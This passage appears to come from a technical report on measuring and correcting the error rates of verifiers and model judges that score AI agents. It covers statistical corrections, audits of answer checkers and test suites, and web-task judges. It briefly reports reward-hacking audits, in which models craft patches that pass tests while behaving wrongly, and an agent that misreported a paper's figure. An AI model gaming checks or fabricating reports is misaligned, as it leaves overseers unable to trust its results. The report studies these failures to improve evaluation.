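The perfect scores are weak evidence. Even if the ten runs had been a simple random sample, ten correct verdicts would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30% because it is slightly too cautious for very small samples.) Recall is the least certain figure. The credentials judge flagged at most 6 runs in 100 for any agent, so over 280 of its 300 verdicts were negative, and the annotator read only a handful of those. If the judge had missed the behaviour in 2% of them, it would have missed about six cases and found at most 18. Lim and Neo acknowledge that ten labels per judge can reveal a badly miscalibrated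 judge but can't tightly bound its error rate.

The third judge shows why success, or in this case overstepping, has to be defined first. In all three disagreements the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the annotator didn't count as overstepping. The rubric counts any edit, so Lim and Neo reasonably attributed the disagreements to annotator error and kept the judge's figures. But the judge flagged 52 of 300 runs, and at a precision of 0.55 only about 29 of those would count under the annotator's reading. The reported rate of 17% would fall to just under 10%, which is a large change to base on three labels.

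Dropping the two "can't tell" runs can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, since the judge probably makes more mistakes on runs that people find hard. A cautious auditor would calculate the rates twice, once without these runs and once counting them as errors.

### Correcting a reported score

Once the auditors know the error rates, they can use them to correct a score. The verifier accepts a run either because it succeeded and the verifier recognised this, or because it failed and the verifier missed it:

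observed pass rate = true score × TPR + (1 − true score) × FPR.

Collecting the terms in the true score gives

observed pass rate = FPR + true score × (TPR − FPR),

and therefore

true score = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for scores from model judges.

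Suppose the same verifier accepts 30% of a second agent's 1,000 runs, and nobody has labelled any of them. With the error rates from the first agent,

true score = (0.300 − 0.167) / (0.930 − 0.167) = 17.5%.

Nearly half of the 30% score (13.8 points) comes from failures that the verifier accepted. An agent that never succeeded would still score 16.7%. If an agent scored 12%, the formula would give a negative success rate, which could happen by chance in the sample or because the FPR doesn't apply to that agent.

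The raw score is too high when the true score is below FPR / (FPR + FNR), about 70% here, and too low when it is above. At that point the false positives and false negatives cancel, so the raw score is exactly right. Differences between agents are multiplied by J at every score level, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as 7.6.

Using the unweighted rates to correct the first agent's 60% score would give 61.8%, which is further from the true 56.8%.

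A corrected score needs a wider interval than a raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. For the second agent's raw 30%, the usual interval is 27% to 33%, well above 17.5%. Carrying the uncertainty in both error rates through the formula gives roughly 9% to 26%. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations for each of 21 true scores, with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%. Each evaluation used 1,000 runs and 200 labels. The corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while the usual ones almost never did, except near the score where false positives and false negatives cancel.

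They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of labels between true failures and true successes. When the error rates are small, the best ratio of failures to successes is about

(1 / observed pass rate − 1) × √(FPR / FNR).

This ratio is close to one to one for the first agent. It is about 3.6 failures to each success for the second, because a low score depends mostly on the FPR. Auditors don't know which runs truly failed until someone labels them, so in practice they would start with a pilot sample and then choose more runs by the verifier's verdict.

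### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every mistake in the numerator. With J at 0.2 instead of 0.76, the same uncertainty in the pass rate and the error rates would produce an interval nearly four times as wide. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With about 45 human labels for each comparison, the corrected 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 76 to 96 points wide. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%, so those intervals barely narrow it down.

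The correction also assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates on both agents. Suppose the second agent writes more convincing reports, and the verifier accepts 25% of its failures instead of 16.7%. A true score of 17.5% would then appear as 36.9%, which the old error rates would correct to 26.5%. The size of the resulting error is

(1 − true score) × (difference in FPR) / J,

so a difference of 8 points in the FPR makes the corrected score 9 points too high. At a J of 0.2, it would make the score 34 points too high.

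In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where the correction reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and other models judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

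| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first. The shared correction made the error much larger, and its interval still excluded the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, at −21.8 points. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

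Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the two, before sharing a correction. Biology fails this check badly. Mathematics passes, with J at 0.40 and 0.52 and an interval for the difference that included zero. The mathematics result is more worrying, because the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The check also requires labels from both models, which reduces the amount of labelling saved by sharing a correction.

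A verifier's error rates can also vary between kinds of output from a single agent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the TPR and FPR into the estimate, and one version of its method allows the judge's reliability to differ between groups of outputs.

### Labelling some of the new agent's runs

The last row of Fiedler's table uses a different method, prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI requires labelled outputs from the agent being scored, but doesn't assume that the verifier's error rates carry over from elsewhere.

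Suppose people label 100 of the second agent's runs, chosen at random, and find 20 successes. The verifier accepted 33 of those 100 runs and 30% of the other 900. Its acceptance rate on the labelled runs was 13 points too high, so PPI subtracts 13 points from the 30% and estimates a success rate of 17%.

Another way to read the same calculation starts from the human figure of 20%. The verifier accepted 3 points more of the labelled runs than of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many good runs. PPI lowers the human figure by those 3 points. That is a full adjustment for a hint from an unreliable source, and a refinement called PPI++ makes a partial one:

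estimate = human success rate + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled runs − pass rate on labelled runs).

The best λ is the unlabelled share of all runs multiplied by the gap between the success rates of accepted and rejected runs. If the second agent's accepted runs succeed 54% of the time and its rejected runs 2% of the time, λ is 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47, and the estimate is 18.6%. If the verdicts carry no information, the gap and λ are both zero, and the estimate equals the human figure. A useless verifier therefore does no harm here, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero.

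Chen and colleagues proved that, with large samples, PPI++ has the smallest variance that any such method can achieve for yes-or-no labels, and that ordinary PPI always does at least as well as Rogan-Gladen. In their chatbot comparisons, PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. These methods assume that the auditor chose the labelled runs at random. If the auditor sampled by verdict, each label must be weighted. The weighted estimate of 56.8% for the first agent already has the same form, because it combines the success rates of accepted and rejected runs in proportion to their numbers.

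Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen, and their reason is a good one when nobody has labelled the new agent. Reusing the first agent's 200 labels for the second agent's 30% gives three different answers:

| What the auditor carries over from the first agent | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| FPR and FNR (Rogan-Gladen) | 17.5% |
| The average overstatement of 3.2 points (PPI) | 26.8% |
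| Success rates of accepted (88%) and rejected (10%) runs | 33.4% |

If the second agent fails more often but the verifier's error rates on successes and on failures are unchanged, only the first answer is right, because the average overstatement and the precision both change with the base rate. Rogan-Gladen therefore suits old labels and a stable verifier, while PPI++ suits fresh labels. Fresh labels are the safer choice if auditors can collect even a modest number, because it is hard to know without them that a verifier is stable.

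### How many labels a verifier can save

If people have to label the new agent's runs anyway, they could report the share of successes among those runs without using the verifier. With labels for 200 random runs from the second agent, the margin of error would have been about 5 points, smaller than the 9 points from the Rogan-Gladen correction with 200 labels from the first agent. The correction was attractive only because the first agent's labels already existed.

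Combining verdicts with fresh labels does better than either. With an unlimited supply of unlabelled runs, PPI++ needs only a fraction

1 − ρ²

of the labels that people would need on their own, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. For the first agent ρ² is 0.60, so 200 labels could do the work of nearly 500.

That verifier was right on 88.8% of runs, though, while the agent succeeded on only 56.8%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half the labels.

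Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and a verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts is right on 900 of the 1,000. ρ² is highest if the verifier rejects all 100 failures. Its 100 mistakes are then all rejected successes, so half of its 200 rejections are wrong. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and 200 labels combined with the verdicts give as precise an estimate as 360 labels alone. If the mistakes are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, ρ² drops to 0.20, and the 200 labels are equivalent to only about 250. Whenever a verifier makes at least as many mistakes as the agent has failures, at least half of its rejections are wrong, and ρ² stays below one half provided the verifier does better than chance.

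So the saving can shrink as an agent improves, even if the verifier doesn't get worse. A verifier that is right 89% of the time helps much more with an agent that succeeds 57% of the time than with one that succeeds 95% of the time. The limit matters most for model judges that grade frontier models, where the judge may be no better at the task than the model it grades. It matters less where checking is easier than doing, as when a program can look up a reservation in a database.

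Practical savings have been smaller than the limit, including in Dorner and colleagues' own experiments. In the chatbot comparisons by Chen and colleagues, the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. An ordinary interval based on about 45 human labels alone would be roughly 25 points wide, so the judges brought no visible gain. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on similar preference data and found that none of their corrected scores beat plain human labelling, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. By their formula, a judge that is equally reliable on successes and failures has to be right at least 85% of the time before Rogan-Gladen can beat human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini met this condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

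### What to publish with the score

Fiedler's checklist for published results includes the error rates and J with their intervals, the number and source of the labels, and the kinds of uncertainty the intervals cover. A comparison of two agents should also include the difference in J. If J is low or differs between the agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

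Before anyone labelled the second agent's runs, an honest entry for it would give a verifier score of 30.0% and a corrected score of 17.5% (95% interval roughly 9% to 26%). It would also state that the FPR of 16.7% (10.5% to 25.5%) and FNR of 7.0% (4.0% to 12.0%) came from 100 accepted and 100 rejected runs of a different agent, and that the difference in J between the two agents was unknown. That difference is the item most likely to invalidate the others, and a few dozen labels from the new agent would at least show whether the J estimated from the other agent was badly wrong.

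## Error rates found in audits of answer checkers, test suites and model judges

Published audits rarely use a weighted, labelled sample of both accepted and rejected outputs. Some cover only the outputs that a verifier rejected. Others test the verifier on outputs written to have a known correct verdict, or use a model to search for one wrong output that passes. Their headline percentages have different denominators, so a verifier with a figure of 38% in one audit can be better than one with 15% in another.

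### Answer checkers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model make four attempts at each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with answer keys. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software, rejected about 226,000 responses that contained an answer in the required format. Two language models then checked each of these rejected responses, and both marked the answer correct in 87,000 cases (38.5%).

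This is a share of *rejected* responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as over 38% of model-generated responses. The model produced about a million responses. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000 or so, its FNR was about 87,000 / (87,000 + 774,000), or 10%. Any responses without a properly formatted answer would reduce the 774,000 and so raise the rate. Still, a rate of about 10% would fit the other figures that Gupta and Joshi collect. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Elsewhere, such checkers missed 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science, presumably because more of the science answers are phrases.

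Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 responses themselves and found one mistake, so nearly all the false negatives they counted are real. This check could not find correct answers that one of the two models had missed, so the count is more likely too low than too high. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting (such as a missing space) and notation (such as an interval where the key had an inequality).

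An auditor can also test a checker without labelling anything. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 answer keys in 43 ways. Many of the rewrites leave the mathematics unchanged, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced, so rejecting one of these is always a false negative. Four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts on the rewrites.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
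|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes and parsing errors (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. A benchmark score can therefore depend on a setting that, according to Xin, papers almost never report.

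Xin scores each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages are based on between 22,953 and 31,266 answers, even though Xin describes the inputs as identical. The checkers still differ when tested on the same answers. Of 15,704 whitespace and punctuation variants, the string normaliser rejected 4.4%, default Math-Verify 37.2% and the plain setting 50.0%. But those variants make up about half of the test, and it isn't clear how often a real model puts a stray full stop after its answer. Xin calls the results a lower bound on the FNR for real outputs, but that doesn't follow because, as Xin notes, real outputs don't contain the variants at equal rates.

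The cascade correctly judged every equivalent answer it could parse, but it was the only one of the four to accept numbers that were off by one. It accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 such answers tested. These were all the cases where the key was 10,000 or more and none where it was smaller, because the cascade tolerates an error of one part in ten thousand. The fault might never show on a set of school arithmetic problems, but it could affect nearly every question on a set of population figures.

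Some checkers can test an answer without an answer key. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model has to produce a counterexample to a mathematical claim, and a program written for that theorem tests whether it is valid. An author with graduate training reviewed 177 verdicts and upheld 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. One wrong rejection followed from a misleading description of the input format, and the other occurred because the claim was true and the model had correctly reported that no counterexample existed, so neither came from the program's logic. Two errors in 101 acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%, and the reviewer had a stake in the result. Even so, errors were rare in both directions, probably because the program tests the property that defines success and accepts any object that has it.

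### Test suites

Most test suites are written with one solution in mind, so they may require details of that solution that the task never mentioned and reject other correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems where such faults were most likely, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have the fault.

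*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looks for the opposite error. A model tries to write a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch, and the auditors run both patches to confirm the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests stayed the same while the attacker improved, so each figure is a lower bound on the share of tasks with a gap in their tests. Gupta and Joshi give 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25.0% for R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, apparently from an earlier version of the audit.

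A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar comparison for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong and that the longer suite had wrongly rejected the rest.

The attack figures are also shares of tasks, not of failed attempts, so they aren't FPRs. A task counts as hackable if the attacker finds a single bad patch that passes, even if the tests would catch every mistake an agent makes while honestly trying to fix the bug. In the same audit, one-shot attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but models that reviewed 1,344 results from its public leaderboard found only 12 wrong passes (0.9%). On Terminal-Bench 2 they found 4 in 142. The reviews may have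 missed some, but agents seldom seem to pass by accident because of test flaws that an attacker can find.

Adding tests to a suite can catch wrong solutions it previously accepted, but the new tests can also reject correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote for the hackable coding tasks were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Programs that check documents have the same weakness as software tests. At the data company Scale AI, Shi and colleagues generated 603 checking programs for office tasks, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. They then took 38 finished documents and changed the most important number in each one. None of the 38 programs failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it a perfect score, and the other 13 deducted between 0.4% and 10.7% for the error, because the number was one item among many in a weighted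 average. A very high cut-off would have rejected those 13 documents, but no cut-off could have rejected the 25 with perfect scores. The experiment tested only one kind of failure, but that failure would make a financial report useless.

### Three judges on web tasks

The most detailed comparison of model judges comes from Rosset and colleagues, who tested three verifiers on runs by the web agent Fara-7B. The WebVoyager judge uses the agent's final answer and up to the last 30 screenshots, but not its actions. WebJudge uses the actions and the screenshots it rates most relevant, but not the final answer. The Universal Verifier, which the researchers built, uses all three sources and a rubric. They ran each of the two older judges once with its usual model and once with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier also uses.

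In-house experts labelled the first set of 140 runs. J and precision in both tables are worked out from the published rates.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy | Kappa | FPR | FNR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 67% | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 70% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 70% | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 88% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 72% | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 81% |
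| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 89% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 99% |

The second set is the 106 Browserbase runs, with the labels that annotators gave after they had seen the Universal Verifier's verdict.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy | Kappa | FPR | FNR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 48% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% | 0.28 | 22% |
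| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 | 36% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% | 0.48 | 30% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 | 34% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 | 62% |

The base rate of each set can be recovered from the other columns because

accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR).

Let b be the share of runs that succeeded. For the Universal Verifier on the in-house runs, 0.81 = 0.68b + 0.99(1 − b), so b is about 58%, or 81 successes and 59 failures. On the Browserbase runs, 0.88 = 0.69b + 0.92(1 − b), so b is about 17%, which is consistent with the 17 successes in 106 runs counted earlier.

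The best verifier, the Universal Verifier, is right in 99% of its acceptances on the in-house set and about 62% on the Browserbase set. The sets differ in base rate and in the verifier's false positive rate (FPR), and either difference alone would have lowered precision only modestly. Precision would be 93% with the Browserbase base rate and an FPR of 1%, and 92% with the in-house base rate and an FPR of 8%. Together, the two differences lower it to 62%. The verifier wrongly rejected about 26 in-house runs and wrongly accepted fewer than one, but on the Browserbase runs it wrongly rejected about five and wrongly accepted about seven.

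Neither set is an independent test of this verifier. The researchers developed it over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with the in-house labels, so they tested it on the same 140 runs they had used to develop it. Those labels are also based on the same guidelines as the verifier's prompts, and nobody adapted the older judges to them. The Browserbase annotators had read the verifier's reasoning, which could have anchored their labels. The verdicts they saw had a false positive rate of 4%, while three repeat runs of the verifier averaged 8%. Anchoring could explain that difference, but it amounts to only three or four labelled runs.

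The samples are also small. Even if the Universal Verifier had rejected all 59 in-house failures, its true FPR could still be 5%. The Browserbase set has only 17 successes, so each one changes the FNR by almost six points, and missing 5 of them is compatible with a true FNR from 10% to 56%. The Universal Verifier's J is only 0.07 higher than that of the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 on this set, and the difference could easily be chance. Its lower FPR is much better established because it was measured on 89 failures.

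The older judges scored far higher in earlier tests. According to Rosset and colleagues, the WebVoyager judge, using GPT-4V, reached a kappa of 0.70 in its developers' test on 300 tasks, which matched the agreement between their annotators. With GPT-4o it reached 0.31 and 0.13 here. The model, agent, tasks and labelling rules all changed, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.

### What a stronger model changes

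The WebVoyager judge accepted far fewer of the in-house failures with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o, but it rejected many more of the successes. J, which measures how well the judge tells success from failure, rose from 0.31 to 0.46. The FNR still got worse because the judge required more evidence before accepting a run.

In an experiment with the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the model that scored runs against them. GPT-4o accepted 34% of failures and rejected 14% of successes. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the seven models tested, accepting no failures but rejecting 28% of successes. GPT-5.1 accepted 12% of failures and rejected 14% of successes, and it had the highest kappa of the seven. Since the rubrics were the same, the models apparently differed in how much evidence they required to count a run as a success.

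A strict model seems to need guidance about which flaws matter. The human expert developing the Universal Verifier noticed that it was failing runs over trifles, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, and added a rule that separates nitpicks from critical failures. The older judges kept their original prompts when they were switched to GPT-5.2. If those prompts depended on a lenient model overlooking small flaws, a stricter model would be expected to reject more runs. WebJudge's results support this reading. Its false positive rate fell from 22% to 7%, but its false negative rate rose enough to lower J from 0.45 to 0.36.

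Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, found a similar result on the hard part of OSReward, the set of human-labelled runs described earlier. When they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, one judge's balanced accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.4% and another's from 63.2% to 61.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so it falls when J does. They had shortened both judges for the comparison, and the original versions might have performed better.

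Rosset and colleagues conclude that their Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than the underlying model, and they give most credit to how it handles screenshots. The WebVoyager judge puts every screenshot into one prompt, where a decisive detail is easy to miss. The Universal Verifier rates each screenshot against each criterion of the rubric, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. In one run, the agent reported that a captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the verifier found the screenshot of the abstract, which gave the improvement as 2.8%. The verifier also scores each run twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, and treats discrepancies as possible fabrications. A typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

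They also credit the rubric, which they informally estimate produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. One important rule is to score each criterion on its own. For example, an agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest surname and then report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for the second step, because it correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth.

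In the paper's own results, the model seems to matter about as much as the design. With GPT-4o throughout, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failures (its FPR) and rejected 12% of successes (its FNR), for a J of 0.52. The WebVoyager judge had a J of only 0.31 with the same model, so the design helps a lot. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 brought the Universal Verifier's FPR to zero and its J to 0.72. The near-zero FPR that the paper emphasises therefore needed both the design and a strict model.

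*VeriCUA* reports similar results. Its elaborate procedure, running on Gemini 3 Flash, correctly judged 87.2% of all OSReward runs and 70.4% of the hard ones. A judge that made a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 89.7% and 69.7%, respectively. A team that can afford a better model may gain as much from it as from a better procedure, provided the team checks whether the errors have shifted towards wrongly passing or wrongly failing runs.

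### The benchmarks' own verifiers

Human labels covered only 246 runs, so Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier as the reference for almost 3,000 runs on three benchmarks. They compared its outcome verdicts with those of each benchmark's own verifier.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's verifier | Success rate, Universal Verifier | FPR of benchmark's verifier | FNR of benchmark's verifier |
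|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% | 1% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% | 2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% | 17% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% | 24% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% | 14% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% | 17% |

The Universal Verifier, used here as the reference, misses about a third of successes. When the benchmark's verifier correctly accepts one of these, the acceptance is counted as a false positive. If the in-house error rates held for Fara-7B on WebVoyager, the corrected success rate would be (0.379 − 0.01) / 0.67 = 55%, up from the reference's 37.9%. The benchmark's 74.6% would then be about 20 points too high rather than 37. For GPT-5 on the same benchmark, the correction gives an impossible 104%, so the Universal Verifier must reject a smaller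 share of GPT-5's successes than the 32% measured on Fara-7B.

On all three benchmarks, the apparent FPR is higher for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B. A stronger agent may fail in ways that are harder to notice. It also succeeds more often, so there are more successes for the reference to reject by mistake. On WebTailBench, the in-house error rates imply that about 14% of the Fara-7B runs rejected by the Universal Verifier actually succeeded, compared with 31% for GPT-5. This would explain part of the increase, but measuring how much would require human labels on GPT-5's runs.

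The general direction of the result is credible, because the older judges also accepted many attempts that humans labelled as failures. Similarly, no model judge exceeded 70% precision on AgentRewardBench.

### A verifier that may abstain

VeriCUA can abstain, whereas the verifiers described so far must answer yes or no even when a recording doesn't show whether a file was saved. It first explores the application or recording, writes a list of requirements, and then chooses what to inspect, such as a screenshot, a file or a database record. It records the source of each finding and doesn't accept the agent's own statement that it has finished as proof that a requirement is met. It then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it accepts a run if every mandatory requirement is confirmed, rejects it if two separate checks refute one of them, and otherwise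 abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that sees only the task and the final screenshot, and with a program that a model writes for each task. All three ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The study measured them against each benchmark's official checking program and counted abstentions as rejections.

| Environment | Verifier | FPR | FNR | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 100% |
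| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 16.9% | 15.2% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated program | 25.9% | 21.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 21.7% | 27.5% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 70% |

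Counting abstentions as rejections automatically lowers the false positive rate (FPR), since a verifier that always abstained would have an FPR of zero. Readers can use the published figures for OSWorld to work out roughly what happened in its 361 runs.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 114 | 28 | 142 |
| Rejected | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Abstained | 42 | 37 | 79 |
| Total | 160 | 201 | 361 |

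VeriCUA reached a decision on 164 failed runs and accepted 28 of them, or 17%. That is still clearly better than the screenshot judge's 27.9%, although the runs VeriCUA decided were probably easier. Of the 46 successes it missed, it rejected only four and abstained on the rest. Its rejections were almost always right, but one in five of its acceptances was wrong by the official reference. A developer could send the 79 undecided runs, about half of which had succeeded, to people for review.

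Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 false positives to errors in OSWorld's official program, which had marked successful runs as failures. If they are right, VeriCUA wrongly accepted only 10 of 183 failures (5.5%), and the official program wrongly rejected at least 18 of 178 successes (10%). They had an obvious interest in that finding, and the count covers only runs that VeriCUA accepted and the official program rejected. Some of the other two verifiers' false positives may also have been correct acceptances of those 18 runs.

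In a separate, less one-sided check of recorded runs, VeriCUA contradicted the benchmark's label on 81 of 814. Another company's model then judged those 81 without access to either verdict. Its verdicts matched VeriCUA's on 51 and the benchmark's on 20, and were inconclusive on 10. Models share errors, so this isn't as good as a human review, but the disputed labels would be sensible ones for a person to reread first.

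### What predicts the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is rule-based or learned. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker erred only by rejecting correct answers, while they report that a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Other verifiers showed the opposite tendencies. One learned verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker for logic puzzles could accept answers that stated no general rule, although stating one was the task, because it tested whether a model's labels for the examples were right. One trained model just listed labels on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

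A verifier's errors are better predicted by what an output must do to pass. Verifiers that compare an output with an expected answer tend to reject good work that looks different, while those that check a list of conditions tend to accept bad work that fails in some way the list doesn't cover. Shi and colleagues describe both errors in programs that check office work. One program in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark requires a particular result, so it gives no credit to an agent that schedules the right meeting with a small timing offset. Other checks mostly test whether something is there, and give a blank template or an unedited file more than 80%.

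The direction of a verifier's errors also depends on how it handles missing evidence. Shi and colleagues found that one of their judges received a memo's text and tables but not its charts. It marked the items about the charts as correct, while noting that it couldn't verify them. VeriCUA leaves such requirements unconfirmed, so it misses some successes. When Sun and colleagues let it read files and databases as well as the screen on AndroidWorld, its false negative rate fell from 42% to 12%, and the number of false positives stayed at three.

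Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, gave two model verifiers 24 records of network changes, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24. A short set of rules rejected every one, but the researchers had written those rules for exactly these defects, so the comparison favours the rules. The result still suggests that a model judge may not check evidence for known defects unless somebody tells it to.

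The builders of a verifier influence its errors by choosing which kind to prevent. Rosset and colleagues wanted to catch agents that claim to have done more than they did, and their verifier accepts few failures but rejects about three in ten successes. An auditor who knows this much about a verifier can choose which verdicts to read first. These are the rejections if the verifier compares outputs with an expected answer or treats missing evidence as failure, and the acceptances if it works through a list of conditions or gives credit where evidence is missing.

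## Why verifiers are checked less than the agents they score

The audits in the previous section cover only a few verifiers, so they don't show whether auditing is common. Comparing the hours or money that teams spend checking verifiers and agents would directly test whether verifiers are checked less, but no published study appears to have done this. The nearest substitute is how often papers report a check of the verifier, which misses unpublished checks.

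### How often papers report a check

The best count comes from research on text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details from 14,171 conference papers and kept 3,334 on tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. Of these, 679 used a model as a judge.

| Papers that used a model judge | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
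| Compared the judge with human ratings | 254 | 37.4% |
| Had human ratings but reported no comparison | 179 | 26.4% |
| Had no human ratings | 246 | 36.2% |

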